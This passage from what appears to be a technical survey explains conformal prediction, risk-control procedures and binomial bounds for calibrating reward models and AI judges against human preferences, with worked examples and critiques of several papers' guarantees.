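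The conditional theorem, which holds only in the limit, assumes independent draws, ratings with a single peak, and learned quantiles that converge to the true ones. For all but a vanishing share of cases, coverage is then at least

1 − α − O(ρ^(1/3) + √(log n / n)),

where ρ measures the error of the learned quantiles. The theorem leaves the constants in O(·) unspecified, and nobody knows ρ for a real reward model. The cube root also makes convergence slow: even at ρ = 0.001 the first term is 0.1, as large as α itself. More calibration data shrinks the second term but does not improve the quantiles, which come from the training data. And people who disagree sharply about a response can produce exactly the two-peaked ratings that the theorem rules out.

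### Preference pairs and the answer "both"

For a preference pair, the method outputs a set containing "A", "B" or both. A natural misfit is one minus the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. The evaluator finds q as before and includes each answer whose misfit would be at most q. When the scores are close, both answers qualify. If the reward model is very accurate, q can fall below 0.5 and leave some sets empty. The evaluator can then add the higher-scoring response to those sets without reducing coverage. Coverage holds even if the Bradley–Terry formula is a poor model of human choice, because it concerns only the recorded label. Covering the hidden reward behind the label requires the stronger assumptions discussed earlier.

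A set with both answers is never wrong, which makes coverage easy to achieve. Suppose the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and the size of its margin is unrelated to whether it is right. If the sets contain both answers on a share b of pairs, the remaining sets are wrong 25% of the time, so 90% coverage requires

0.25 × (1 − b) = 0.1, which gives b = 0.6.

The reward model leaves 60% of pairs undecided and still misranks a quarter of the rest. In general, when confidence is uninformative and the error rate ε is above α, the conformal set must be "both" for a share 1 − α/ε of pairs. More informative confidence can reduce this share at the same accuracy, as the last row shows.

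| Reward model | Pairs with "both" at 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Ranks by coin flip | 80% |
| 75% accurate, uninformative margins | 60% |
| 75% accurate, with margins that separate an easy half (95% accurate) from a hard half (55%) | 33% |

All three have valid 90% coverage, so an evaluator who reports coverage for preference pairs should also report how many pairs received a single answer.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of small prediction heads, an ensemble of fine-tuned adapters, random dropout and a Bayesian linear head. None is conformal. They estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, for example by measuring how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Each method gives a score r and an uncertainty u, which the study combines into an interval r ± βu. The study counts a prediction as confident when the intervals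 of the two responses do not overlap, which corresponds to a set with a single answer.

The study trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested them on the first RewardBench. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. The bounds on preference probabilities were well calibrated on average, with an error below 0.01. But this error only measures whether the bounds hold on average within groups of similar predictions, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have zero error.

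The two approaches work well together. An evaluator can take any of the four methods and choose β by split conformal prediction. The misfit of a labelled pair is 0 if the reward model ranks it correctly, and otherwise

e = |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)| / (u(x, y₁) + u(x, y₂)),

the value of β at which the two intervals touch. Setting β to the k-th smallest misfit guarantees marginal coverage of the human choice, however poor the uncertainty estimates are. Their quality decides how often the answer is "both".

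### Intervals around an AI judge's rating

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, built conformal intervals for language models that rate text. They predicted the human rating from the log probabilities that the model assigned to each possible rating. They tested nine interval methods with three judge models, calibrating on half of each dataset and testing on the other half, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The intervals aim to cover the average of three annotators' ratings for summaries and one overall quality rating for reasoning tasks. The results for summaries do not extend to an individual annotator's rating, which can differ from the average.

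The table shows some results for GPT-4o mini at a target coverage of 90%. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, and DROP contains about 200 reasoning examples. Besides conformalised quantile regression (CQR), the table includes R2CCP, which estimates a probability density over the rating scale and keeps the densest region, and CHR, which searches an estimated histogram for the shortest interval.

| Method | SummEval fluency: coverage, width | SummEval coherence: coverage, width | DROP: coverage, width |
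|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 92.9%, 1.44 | 93.2%, 2.87 | 96.7%, 3.82 |
| R2CCP | 89.4%, 0.92 | 89.6%, 2.62 | 84.7%, 2.43 |
| CHR | 88.9%, 0.94 | 83.0%, 2.41 | 68.9%, 1.86 |

The scale runs from 1 to 5, so an interval 3.82 wide excludes almost nothing. This is the rating version of answering "both".

The low figures for CHR and R2CCP are more worrying, because split conformal prediction has at least 90% coverage on average at every sample size. A small sample makes the coverage vary from split to split, but an average over 30 splits should still come within about two points of 90% or exceed it. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets are too small for good calibration, and they found that R2CCP's average coverage rose towards 90% as they added calibration data. But a small sample alone would not lower the average to 68.9%, so some condition of the theorem did not hold in the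 implementation. One possible cause is using the same cases to fit the interval model and to calibrate it.

Human ratings can take only certain values, so Sheng and colleagues rounded the ends of each interval to possible ratings, which recovered much of the missing coverage. Moving an end inwards to the nearest possible rating loses no coverage, and moving it outwards can gain some. R2CCP's coverage on DROP rose to 89.2%, but CHR's reached only 78.9%. The midpoint of the interval was also a better estimate of the human rating than the judge's own score. For the fluency of summaries, using the midpoint cut GPT-4o mini's mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. When the researchers calibrated on one summary dataset and tested on another, most settings missed the 90% target, as expected when exchangeability fails.

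In a follow-up, *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) combines several judges by taking a weighted average of the ends of their intervals. Averaging valid intervals doesn't necessarily give a valid one, so Liu calibrates the combined interval again on separate data. If the weights are fixed in advance, the rank argument guarantees marginal coverage of the human rating. The separate sample is only 10% of the data, or about 20 cases for the smallest datasets, which is small enough that the exact rank matters. The proof uses the rank ⌈0.9 × 21⌉ = 19, which gives 90.5% coverage on average. But Liu describes the method as using the ordinary 90% quantile, and if that means the 18th smallest of 20 misfits, the average coverage is only 18/21, or 85.7%.

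### Lower bounds on the chance of success

A process reward model scores a partial solution, such as the first three steps of a proof. Users often read the score as the probability that the language model will go on to reach the correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this on mathematics problems and found that the scores were often far too high. They generated eight solutions to each of 500 training questions, then eight continuations from each intermediate step. Using the share of correct continuations as the label, they fine-tuned the process reward model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate.

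To measure the improvement, they grouped cases with similar predictions and averaged the gap between predicted and observed success. On problems from the AIME competition, which are harder than the training questions, the gap for one model fell from 0.51 to 0.07. A small gap does not mean that the predictions are informative because, as the researchers point out, predicting the average success rate for every case would make the gap zero.

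The calibrated scores determine how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For p = 0.1 and C = 0.99, N is 44. If the process reward model wrongly gives p = 0.5, N is only 7, and the chance of at least one success falls to 52%. Because overestimates of p lead to too few attempts, Park, Greenewald and colleagues use the predicted 10% quantile as a cautious value for p. With a maximum of 64 attempts, this cut computation by about two thirds for one model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 85.7%. With the original scores, the model made about one attempt per problem and its accuracy was 75.7%.

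The theorem behind this method uses one-sided conformalised quantile regression. It gives a success probability of at least C(1 − β̃), where β̃ is the chance that the true p lies below the predicted quantile. The theorem establishes only that β̃ is at least the nominal 10% and depends on the held-out data, so it does not give a value for β̃. An evaluator could set β̃ in advance by subtracting the conformal correction q from the predicted quantile, or could leave the prediction unchanged, count how often it was too high on held-out cases and compute a binomial bound on β̃.

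The theorem also states the result for each individual problem, but the proof supports only an average over problems. For the share β̃ of problems where the prediction is too high, the success probability may be close to zero. Even the average result assumes unlimited attempts and a perfect way to recognise a correct solution. The bound also covers the share of successes observed in the labels, not the underlying probability. For example, a step with a true success probability of 0.3 produces no correct answer in eight attempts about 6% of the time.

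This guarantee is for a sampling budget, and it can hold if new problems resemble the calibration problems and the language model stays the same. It would not hold for a training weight, because training the language model changes its chance of finishing a solution from a given step, which makes the labels out of date.

### Intervals and sets as training weights

UARM's intervals are meant for training. Its target is GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and standardises their scores within the group. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a concise, helpful response scores 8 and a padded one gets a mistaken 20. The group average is 9, so the algorithm pushes the policy away from the good response and strongly towards the bad one. UARM multiplies the standardised score of response i by

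wᵢ = V / (V + σᵢ²),

where σᵢ² is a noise variance computed from the width of the response's interval, and V is the variance of the scores in the group minus the average noise variance. A wide interval therefore reduces a response's influence.

The formula overstates the noise. Pan and colleagues assume a normal distribution at this step, so a 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide. They divide the full width by 1.645, which gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. Variation in ratings also differs from error in the score. If a response divides people evenly, its interval is wide even when the reward model predicts the median perfectly.

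The coverage guarantee does not hold for the weighted data. Suppose half of the intervals are narrow and cover 80% of ratings, and the other half are wide and cover all of them. Overall coverage is the guaranteed 90%. If training gives the narrow intervals nine times the weight of the wide ones, the weighted coverage is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%, because the weights favour the intervals that cover too few ratings. Policy training also changes which responses appear, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration sample. Calibration data can be reweighted for a changed policy, but UARM does not do this. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts could make the intervals unreliable. They say in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, but they test only the reward model's predictions and leave policy training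 to future work.

In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did train policies, using conformal sets of generated answers to weight preference pairs. In the main version, an answer has a low misfit if the language model produces it often in repeated samples or if it resembles the most frequent answer. They use 100 calibration cases per dataset to set thresholds for 50% and 80% coverage. A pair's weight depends on which sets its two answers belong to. This weight multiplies the pair's loss in training, either for a reward model or for a policy trained directly on preferences.

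Coverage here is the probability, averaged over prompts, that a set contains at least one correct answer. A set of ten answers can include nine wrong ones and still count toward coverage, so membership does not show that a particular answer is reliable. It is even weaker evidence that the preference label is right. A set reaches higher coverage by admitting less typical answers, which makes membership weaker evidence for any single answer. Chen and colleagues nevertheless treat the set with higher coverage as the more reliable one.

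The method still raised the average score by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 across three language models and three datasets, compared with the same training without weights. On summaries, the new policies won 56% to 64% of direct comparisons. GPT-4o judged all of these outputs, so the gains are relative to an AI judge's preferences. They suggest that the weights are a useful heuristic, but no theorem connects the 50% and 80% coverage levels to the errors of the trained reward model or policy. A developer who wants a guarantee for either needs a new held-out sample drawn after training.

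## Choosing a threshold with a controlled error rate

A developer can accept the reward model's verdict on a pair only when the difference between the two scores exceeds a cut-off λ, and send the remaining pairs to people. Similarly, a filter for single responses accepts those that score above λ and rejects the rest. A higher λ usually makes the accepted verdicts more reliable but leaves more pairs for people to judge. The evaluator therefore looks for the lowest cut-off that keeps the error rate within a limit α.

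As with the filters described earlier, the limit can apply to either the joint or the selective error rate. The joint error rate is the share of all cases that the reward model accepts and gets wrong, while the selective error rate is the share of accepted cases that it gets wrong. Raising λ never increases the joint rate, because a stricter cut-off never lets in a new error. It can increase the selective rate, however, because the verdicts it removes may be mostly correct. Some procedures work only for the joint rate.

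### Bias from choosing the cut-off on the data

Suppose an evaluator labels 500 pairs, tries many cut-offs and keeps the lowest one with an observed selective error rate below 10%. The evaluator chose that cut-off because its observed rate was below 10%, so reporting the rate as evidence would be circular.

The true rate will often be higher. Suppose it equals the 10% limit at λ = 2 and is higher at every lower cut-off. In about half of all samples, the observed rate at λ = 2 is below 10%. The evaluator then chooses a cut-off of 2 or lower, and the true rate usually exceeds the limit. A lucky run of correct verdicts at any lower cut-off has the same effect, so the chance of exceeding the limit is about half or more. Collecting more labels reduces the size of the excess but does not make it less frequent.

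Splitting the labels in two avoids this bias, as it does when choosing between reward models. Other procedures use all the labels both to choose the cut-off and to guarantee its error rate.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed conformal risk control for losses that never increase as the cut-off gets stricter. The joint error is one such loss. Let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if the reward model accepts case i at cut-off λ and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let B be the largest possible loss, which is 1 here.

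1. Fix α and label n cases.
2. For each λ, add up the n losses, add B, and divide by n + 1.
3. Use the smallest λ for which the result is at most α. If there is none, refuse every case.

As a formula,

λ̂ = the smallest λ with (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the n labelled cases and the next case are exchangeable, then E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α. The proof compares λ̂ with λ′, the cut-off the evaluator would choose if the next case's loss were also known. λ′ is the smallest cut-off at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The procedure for choosing λ̂ uses the worst value, B, in place of the unknown loss, so λ̂ is at least as strict as λ′, and the next case's loss at λ̂ is no larger than at λ′. The choice of λ′ does not depend on the order of the cases, so the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average loss, which is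 at most α. When the loss is 1 for an interval that misses the label and 0 otherwise, the procedure is the same as split conformal prediction.

This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration samples. With 500 cases and α = 0.05, the rule allows 24 accepted errors, since (24 + 1)/501 is just under 0.05. If the reward model's overall error rate is above 5%, the chosen cut-off has a true joint error rate above 5% in about 47% of calibration samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar spread in a test on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels that the model missed. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images, the measured risk over 1,000 random splits averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If those values were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded 0.1.

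### Upper-bound calibration

A developer who calibrates once usually needs the limit to hold for that one calibration. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, replace the average loss with an upper confidence bound:

1. Fix α and δ, and label n independent cases.
2. For each λ, compute an upper bound on the risk that would hold with probability 1 − δ if λ were the only cut-off under consideration.
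3. Start at the strictest cut-off and lower λ for as long as the bound stays below α. Use the last λ that meets this condition.

The true risk at the chosen threshold is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled sample. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound when each loss is 0 or 1.

If the true risk never increases with λ, only one bound has to hold, even though the evaluator looks at many. It is the bound at λ*, the cut-off where the true risk equals α. The procedure can end at a cut-off with a higher risk only by going below λ*, and to do so it must find a bound below α at λ*. That bound would be lower than the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ, whether or not the evaluator knows where λ* is.

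With 500 cases, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this procedure allows 18 accepted errors instead of 24. The chance that the true joint rate exceeds 5% falls from about 47% to about 9%.

Neither procedure limits the selective rate, which can be far higher than the joint rate.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each cut-off as a hypothesis to test, which removes the need for a risk that only falls. For the selective error rate, with fixed-sequence testing, the procedure is:

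1. Fix α, δ, a finite list of cut-offs and the order in which to test them. The usual order runs from strictest to most lenient.
2. For the next cut-off, count the accepted cases, m, and the errors among them, k. Compute the p-value P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k), the chance of so few errors if the true selective rate were α.
3. If the p-value is at most δ, the cut-off passes, and the evaluator moves on to the next one. At the first failure, stop.
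4. Use any cut-off that passed, normally the most lenient.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every cut-off that passed has a true selective error rate of at most α. To pass any cut-off whose true rate is above α, the procedure must pass the first such cut-off in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The argument would not hold if the evaluator chose the order after seeing the labels, or kept testing after a cut-off failed.

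Passing the test means the same as having an exact upper bound, at confidence 1 − δ, of at most α. Suppose an evaluator with 500 labelled pairs sets α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 and gets these results:

| Accept if the score difference exceeds | Accepted | Disagreements with people | Observed rate | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| 1.5 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 8.9% |
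| 1 | 360 | 29 | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 500 | 49 | 9.8% | 11.7% |

The cut-off of 1.5 passes, because 20 disagreements among 300 accepted pairs give an upper bound of 8.9%. The cut-off of 1 fails, so testing stops and the evaluator may not use 0.7, even though its bound is below 10%. The reward model therefore decides 60% of pairs and people decide the rest. An evaluator who looked only at the observed rates would have accepted the reward model's verdict on every pair.

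The Bonferroni correction tests each of the six cut-offs at level δ/6 and does not require testing them in a particular order. But the p-value at a cut-off of 1.5 is about 0.03, above the correction's limit of 0.017. The most lenient cut-off to pass would therefore be 2, and the reward model would decide only 40% of pairs.

Testing the cut-offs in a bad order reduces the number of cases decided but does not affect validity. The most common mistake is to start with a cut-off that accepts too few cases. At α = δ = 0.1, a cut-off that accepts fewer than 22 cases fails even if none of them is an error, and a failure at the first cut-off ends the procedure. In an image classification test, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out cut-offs that accepted fewer than 25 cases. An evaluator can choose a sensible starting point by running the reward model on separate, unlabelled pairs to see how many each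 cut-off would accept.

Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once, such as limits on the selective error rate and on the share of good responses that a filter rejects. A cut-off then passes only if the largest of its p-values is at most δ.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al.) applies fixed-sequence testing to AI judges that compare two responses. The same guarantee would hold if a reward model's score difference replaced the judge's confidence.

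Jung and colleagues found that the judges' own probabilities overstated their agreement with people. They therefore prompted each judge five times, using five example judgements from a different annotator each time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo, this roughly halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement.

They also arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, evaluates every pair. Pairs on which its confidence is too low go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and those that GPT-3.5-turbo also leaves undecided go to GPT-4-turbo. Each judge has its own cut-off, calibrated on the pairs that the earlier judges left undecided, with a failure probability of δ/3. The cascade's selective error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it is within the limit if all three are.

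The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 calibration cases, δ = 0.1 and a target of 90% agreement with people. Jung and colleagues repeated it over 1,000 random splits and counted how often agreement on the test cases reached the target.

| Method | Pairs decided | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
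| Cascade with the same 90% rule | 64.6% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, lowest cut-off with observed error below 10% | 5.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, same rule | 9.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, same rule | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

With a cut-off chosen from the observed error rate, GPT-4-turbo missed the target in over half of the splits, close to the one in two predicted above. It decided only two percentage points more pairs than the tested cascade. The cascade met the target about as often as δ = 0.1 requires, and it used GPT-4-turbo for 43.5% of its decisions.

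On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the cascade decided 63.2% of pairs at a target of 85% and met the target in 91.0% of splits. On Auto-J, a benchmark that allows ties, it decided 42.6% of pairs at a target of 80% and met the target in 90.2% of splits. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't show how many pairs current models can decide. Better judges would raise the share of pairs decided, while the success rate depends on δ.

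The proof in *Trust or Escalate* has a gap because it applies the upper bound at the chosen cut-off as if that cut-off had been fixed in advance. The fixed-sequence argument closes this gap for a single judge with a finite list of cut-offs.

People also disagree more on the undecided pairs. In a sample of Chatbot Arena pairs with three to five annotators each, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on decided pairs and 81.5% on undecided ones. A single label will therefore be less reliable than usual for the pairs that go to people.

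Jung and colleagues also calibrated on responses from one set of chatbots and tested on responses from others. The cascade still met the target in more than 90% of splits at every level they tried, although at the 85% level it decided only 55.4% of pairs. This suggests that the method tolerates a modest change of policy, but no theorem guarantees it.

### More than two candidates

Best-of-n requires choosing among many responses, which makes confidence a poor guide, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. They measured how often a stricter cut-off went with lower agreement, where 0 means never and about 0.5 means confidence is useless. For the judge Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with 20. They attribute the increase to the judge having to spread its probability over more options.

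Their method has two stages:

1. On the calibration cases, find the judge's rank for the response that people preferred. Let k be the conformal quantile of these ranks, so that the judge's top k candidates include the preferred response with probability at least 1 − α.
2. For each new case, shortlist the top k. Pick the best of them only if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a cut-off, chosen by fixed-sequence testing so that the error rate is at most ε when the shortlist contains the preferred response.

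The combined claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, accepted picks match the human choice with probability at least (1 − ε)(1 − α). This lower bound is 81% when ε and α are both 0.1.

The claim depends on more than the cases being exchangeable or independent. The shortlist includes the preferred response in 90% of cases overall, but the rate could be lower among the accepted ones. Li and colleagues assume that the shortlist's miss rate does not rise as the lead grows, and they support this with data. The shortlist's guarantee is also only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration samples, so δ does not account for an unlucky one. An evaluator can avoid both problems by fixing k on separate data and running fixed-sequence testing with a 19% limit on all wrong picks among the accepted cases, including those where the shortlist missed the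 preferred response.

Li and colleagues tested the method with ten candidates, a target of 81% and δ = 0.1, using half of about 3,000 cases for calibration. The table gives the ranges across four datasets for GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with people on 54% to 60% of cases when it had to decide them all.

| Method | Cases decided | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 50–58% | 72–79% |
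| Two stages | 64–72% | 95–97% |

The improvement is large, but the single-stage method's low success rate is puzzling. Li and colleagues attribute it to the broken link between confidence and agreement. In theory, however, fixed-sequence testing is valid without that link and would only decide fewer cases. Noise in the test half explains part of the shortfall, since a procedure with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would appear to fail in roughly 18% of splits when the two halves are the same size. Noise can't explain the results for the smallest judge, Llama-3-8B, whose average agreement under the single-stage method was below the target in most settings. The implementation probably departed from the procedure, for example by continuing after a failed test. The comparison is weaker evidence that single-stage testing is invalid than that a shortlist helps the judge decide more cases.

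### Average control of the selective error rate

Conformal risk control does not apply directly to the selective rate, because no loss that only falls with λ represents it. A suitable loss for one case is

ℓ(λ) = 1 if the reward model accepts the case and is wrong, 0 if it accepts and is right, and α if it does not accept.

The average of this loss is at most α exactly when the selective error rate is at most α. But the loss rises from 0 to α when a stricter cut-off drops a correct verdict. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that, for losses that can rise, conformal risk control can fail so badly that the expected loss is close to the maximum. Their fix replaces each loss with its largest value at that cut-off or any stricter one. This doesn't help with the selective loss, because the strictest option is to accept nothing, which has a loss of α, so every replaced loss is at least α. Adding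 B then pushes the average above α at every cut-off, and the procedure accepts no cases.

Two papers from 2026 give guarantees without this repair. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, requires the rule that chooses the cut-off to be stable. Take n + 1 exchangeable cases. Let λ₋ᵢ be the cut-off that the rule chooses without case i, and λ₊ the one it chooses with all of them. The rule is β-stable if

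E[average of ℓᵢ(λ₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[average of ℓᵢ(λ₊)] + β.

The left-hand side is the expected loss on a new case, since each case is held out once. If the rule keeps the average loss on the data it uses at or below α, the expected loss on a new case is at most α + β. Conformal risk control with a nonincreasing loss satisfies a version of this condition with β = 0.

For the selective loss, Angelopoulos proves that

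β = 2 max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places that the cut-off moves in the ranking of cases by confidence when one case is left out. With 999 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and an average K of 5, β is 0.9 percentage points. K tends to be small if the error rate falls clearly as confidence rises. It can be large if the error rate stays close to α over a wide range of cut-offs, because one case can then move the chosen cut-off a long way.

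Angelopoulos states the limit on the selective error rate as α + β. The bound on the loss implies only α + β / P(accept), because it limits errors as a share of all cases, not just accepted ones. If the reward model accepts 60% of pairs, a β of 0.9 percentage points adds 1.5 points to the limit. The evaluator also doesn't know E[K], which Angelopoulos suggests estimating by resampling the calibration data. The published limit is therefore approximate, even though the theorem holds at every sample size.

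Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, need no stability assumption, but the list of cut-offs must be finite and the cases independent. They also require the strictest cut-off to have a true risk of at most α. With m cut-offs, the expected loss under conformal risk control is then at most α + D, where

D = B√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

Testing more cut-offs makes it more likely that a bad one will look acceptable by chance. Suppose the strictest cut-off has no loss, each of the others has a true risk of 13%, and errors are independent between cut-offs. With 300 cases and α = 0.1, each bad cut-off looks acceptable in about 5% of samples. The expected loss of the selected cut-off is about 5% with ten bad cut-offs and about 12% with 50.

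With 100 cut-offs and B = 1, D takes these values:

| Calibration cases | D |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points |

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that an excess of order √(log m / n) is unavoidable for this rule in the worst case, so a better proof could improve only the constants. To bring the expected loss down to α, the evaluator can run the rule with α − D, provided the strictest cut-off has a true risk of at most α − D. For the selective loss, refusing every case does not meet this condition because its loss is exactly α, so the evaluator would need to know of a cut-off whose true risk is at most α − D.

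For a single cut-off on a reward model's confidence, Learn then Test is usually the better choice. It needs neither an estimate of K nor an allowance for D, and its limit holds with high probability. Angelopoulos's stability theorem is more useful when the evaluator has to set many parameters at once, because it applies to any number of them.

### Selecting good outputs from a batch

A developer may have a batch of responses and want to release as many as possible without checking them by hand. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) limits the share of bad outputs among those selected for release. Conformal sets do not provide this guarantee, because their coverage over all cases need not hold for the selected ones. Gui, Jin and Ren tested their method on question answering and on model-written X-ray reports.

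1. Define a bad output, for example one that experts rate at or below some level. Use part of the labelled data to train a score that predicts quality. A reward model can supply this score.
2. For each new output, count the bad outputs in the calibration sample that score at least as high. Add 1 and divide by the size of the calibration sample plus 1. The result is the output's p-value.
3. Sort the p-values of the M new outputs. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/M, and select the outputs with the k smallest p-values. This step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests.

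Suppose there are 499 calibration cases, 1,000 new responses and α = 0.1. A new response has a p-value of (1 + 4)/500 = 0.01 if four bad calibration cases score at least as high. If 100 new responses have a p-value of 0.01 or less, the procedure can select all of them, because 0.1 × 100 / 1,000 = 0.01. On average, at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 bad responses would have p-values this low, which is 10% of the 100 selected.

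The guarantee holds at every sample size if there are no ties in the scores and each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, conditional on the other new cases. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad outputs among those selected. The limit applies to the average over calibration samples and batches, unlike the limit from Learn then Test. A batch with no selections counts as zero. If every output in a batch is bad, the procedure can still select some of them up to 10% of the time. Gui and colleagues' method therefore suits a developer who processes many batches and can tolerate a bad one, while Learn then Test is better for someone who needs a single cut-off to work for months.

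### Limiting the worst losses

An average can hide rare but severe harm. If 98% of responses have a toxicity of 0 and 2% have a toxicity of 1, the average is 0.02. The average over the worst 10% of responses, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.9, is 0.2. CVaR at level β is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of cases.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses upper-bound calibration to limit CVaR and similar measures. For each calibration prompt, the language model writes several responses, a machine scores their toxicity and people rate them. The system keeps the responses with a machine score below a cut-off λ, and the loss is the worst human rating among them. Raising λ keeps more responses, so it never lowers the loss. The procedure starts with the lowest cut-off and raises it while an upper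 bound on CVaR stays at or below α. The guarantee holds even if the machine score is badly wrong, but the developer then has to generate more responses to find an acceptable one.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem holds only in the limit of large samples, although they describe their guarantees as finite-sample. They compute the upper bound from the sample CVaR, its standard error and a normal approximation. They also give two bounds that are valid at every sample size, but these are more conservative because each bounds all the quantiles of the loss at once.

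One of these bounds uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability 1 − δ, the observed share of losses below any level differs from the true share by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). For 6,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, this is 1.75 percentage points. The bound therefore has to treat the top 1.75% of losses as the largest possible, and these make up 17.5% of the worst tenth. With 500 prompts, they would make up 61% of the worst tenth, so the bound on CVaR would be above 0.6 even if no response in the sample were toxic. The other bound, which uses Berk–Jones statistics, is tighter for extreme quantiles but takes longer to compute.

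Chen and colleagues compared the three versions on 10,000 prompts, using 60% of them for calibration. Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each prompt. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a version of it retrained on skewed data as the machine score. All three versions kept the average CVaR on test prompts within the target. The asymptotic version came closest to the target and needed the fewest responses per prompt. The experiment shows that the normal approximation works well with about 6,000 calibration prompts, but it doesn't show whether it works with a few hundred. With so few prompts, the worst tenth contains only a few dozen cases, and an evaluator who needs a guarantee has to accept one of the wider bounds.

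## Certifying several groups from one sample

An evaluator labels 2,000 preference pairs drawn at random from a chatbot's traffic. The reward model misranks 95 of the 1,900 English pairs and 40 of the 100 Welsh pairs. The overall error rate is 6.75%, with an exact 95% upper bound of 7.7%, so the evaluator can certify that this rate is below 8%. But the 95% lower bound on the Welsh error rate is about 32%.

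The overall risk is the average of the group risks, weighted by each group's share p_g of the population:

R = Σ_g p_g R_g.

A limit of α on R therefore guarantees only that the risk in group g is at most α / p_g, which is uninformative when the group's share p_g is α or less.

### A bound for each group

For a fixed reward model, the evaluator can compute a separate binomial bound from the pairs in each group. The number of Welsh pairs in a random sample depends on chance, but given that number, the pairs are independent draws from Welsh traffic, so the bound is valid. The groups can overlap, so a Welsh pair about medicine counts in both the Welsh and medical samples.

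An evaluator who computes more bounds is more likely to get at least one wrong, as when choosing the best of several reward models. The Bonferroni correction gives the bound for each of m groups a failure probability of δ/m. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most the sum of these probabilities, m × δ/m = δ, even if the groups overlap.

This requires few extra cases, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of m. The table shows how many error-free cases each group needs for a 1% limit when δ = 0.05.

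| Number of groups | Failure probability per group | Error-free cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 299 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 597 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 757 |
| 1,275 | 0.00004 | 1,010 |

How the evaluator draws the sample matters much more. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, collecting 597 of its cases takes about 59,700 random draws on average, and about 64,000 draws are needed for a 95% chance of getting enough. Stratified sampling, which draws a set number of cases from each group, needs 20 × 597 = 11,940 labels for all 20 groups. When the group is visible in the prompt, as a language is, the evaluator can screen prompts before any labeling and send annotators only the required number from each group.

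If stratified sampling is impossible, the evaluator can divide δ unequally, provided the division is fixed in advance. If the rare group gets 0.04 and the other 19 groups split the remaining 0.01 evenly, the rare group needs only 321 cases, or about 32,100 random draws. The other groups then need 752 cases each, which a sample of that size easily provides if each group makes up at least 3% of traffic.

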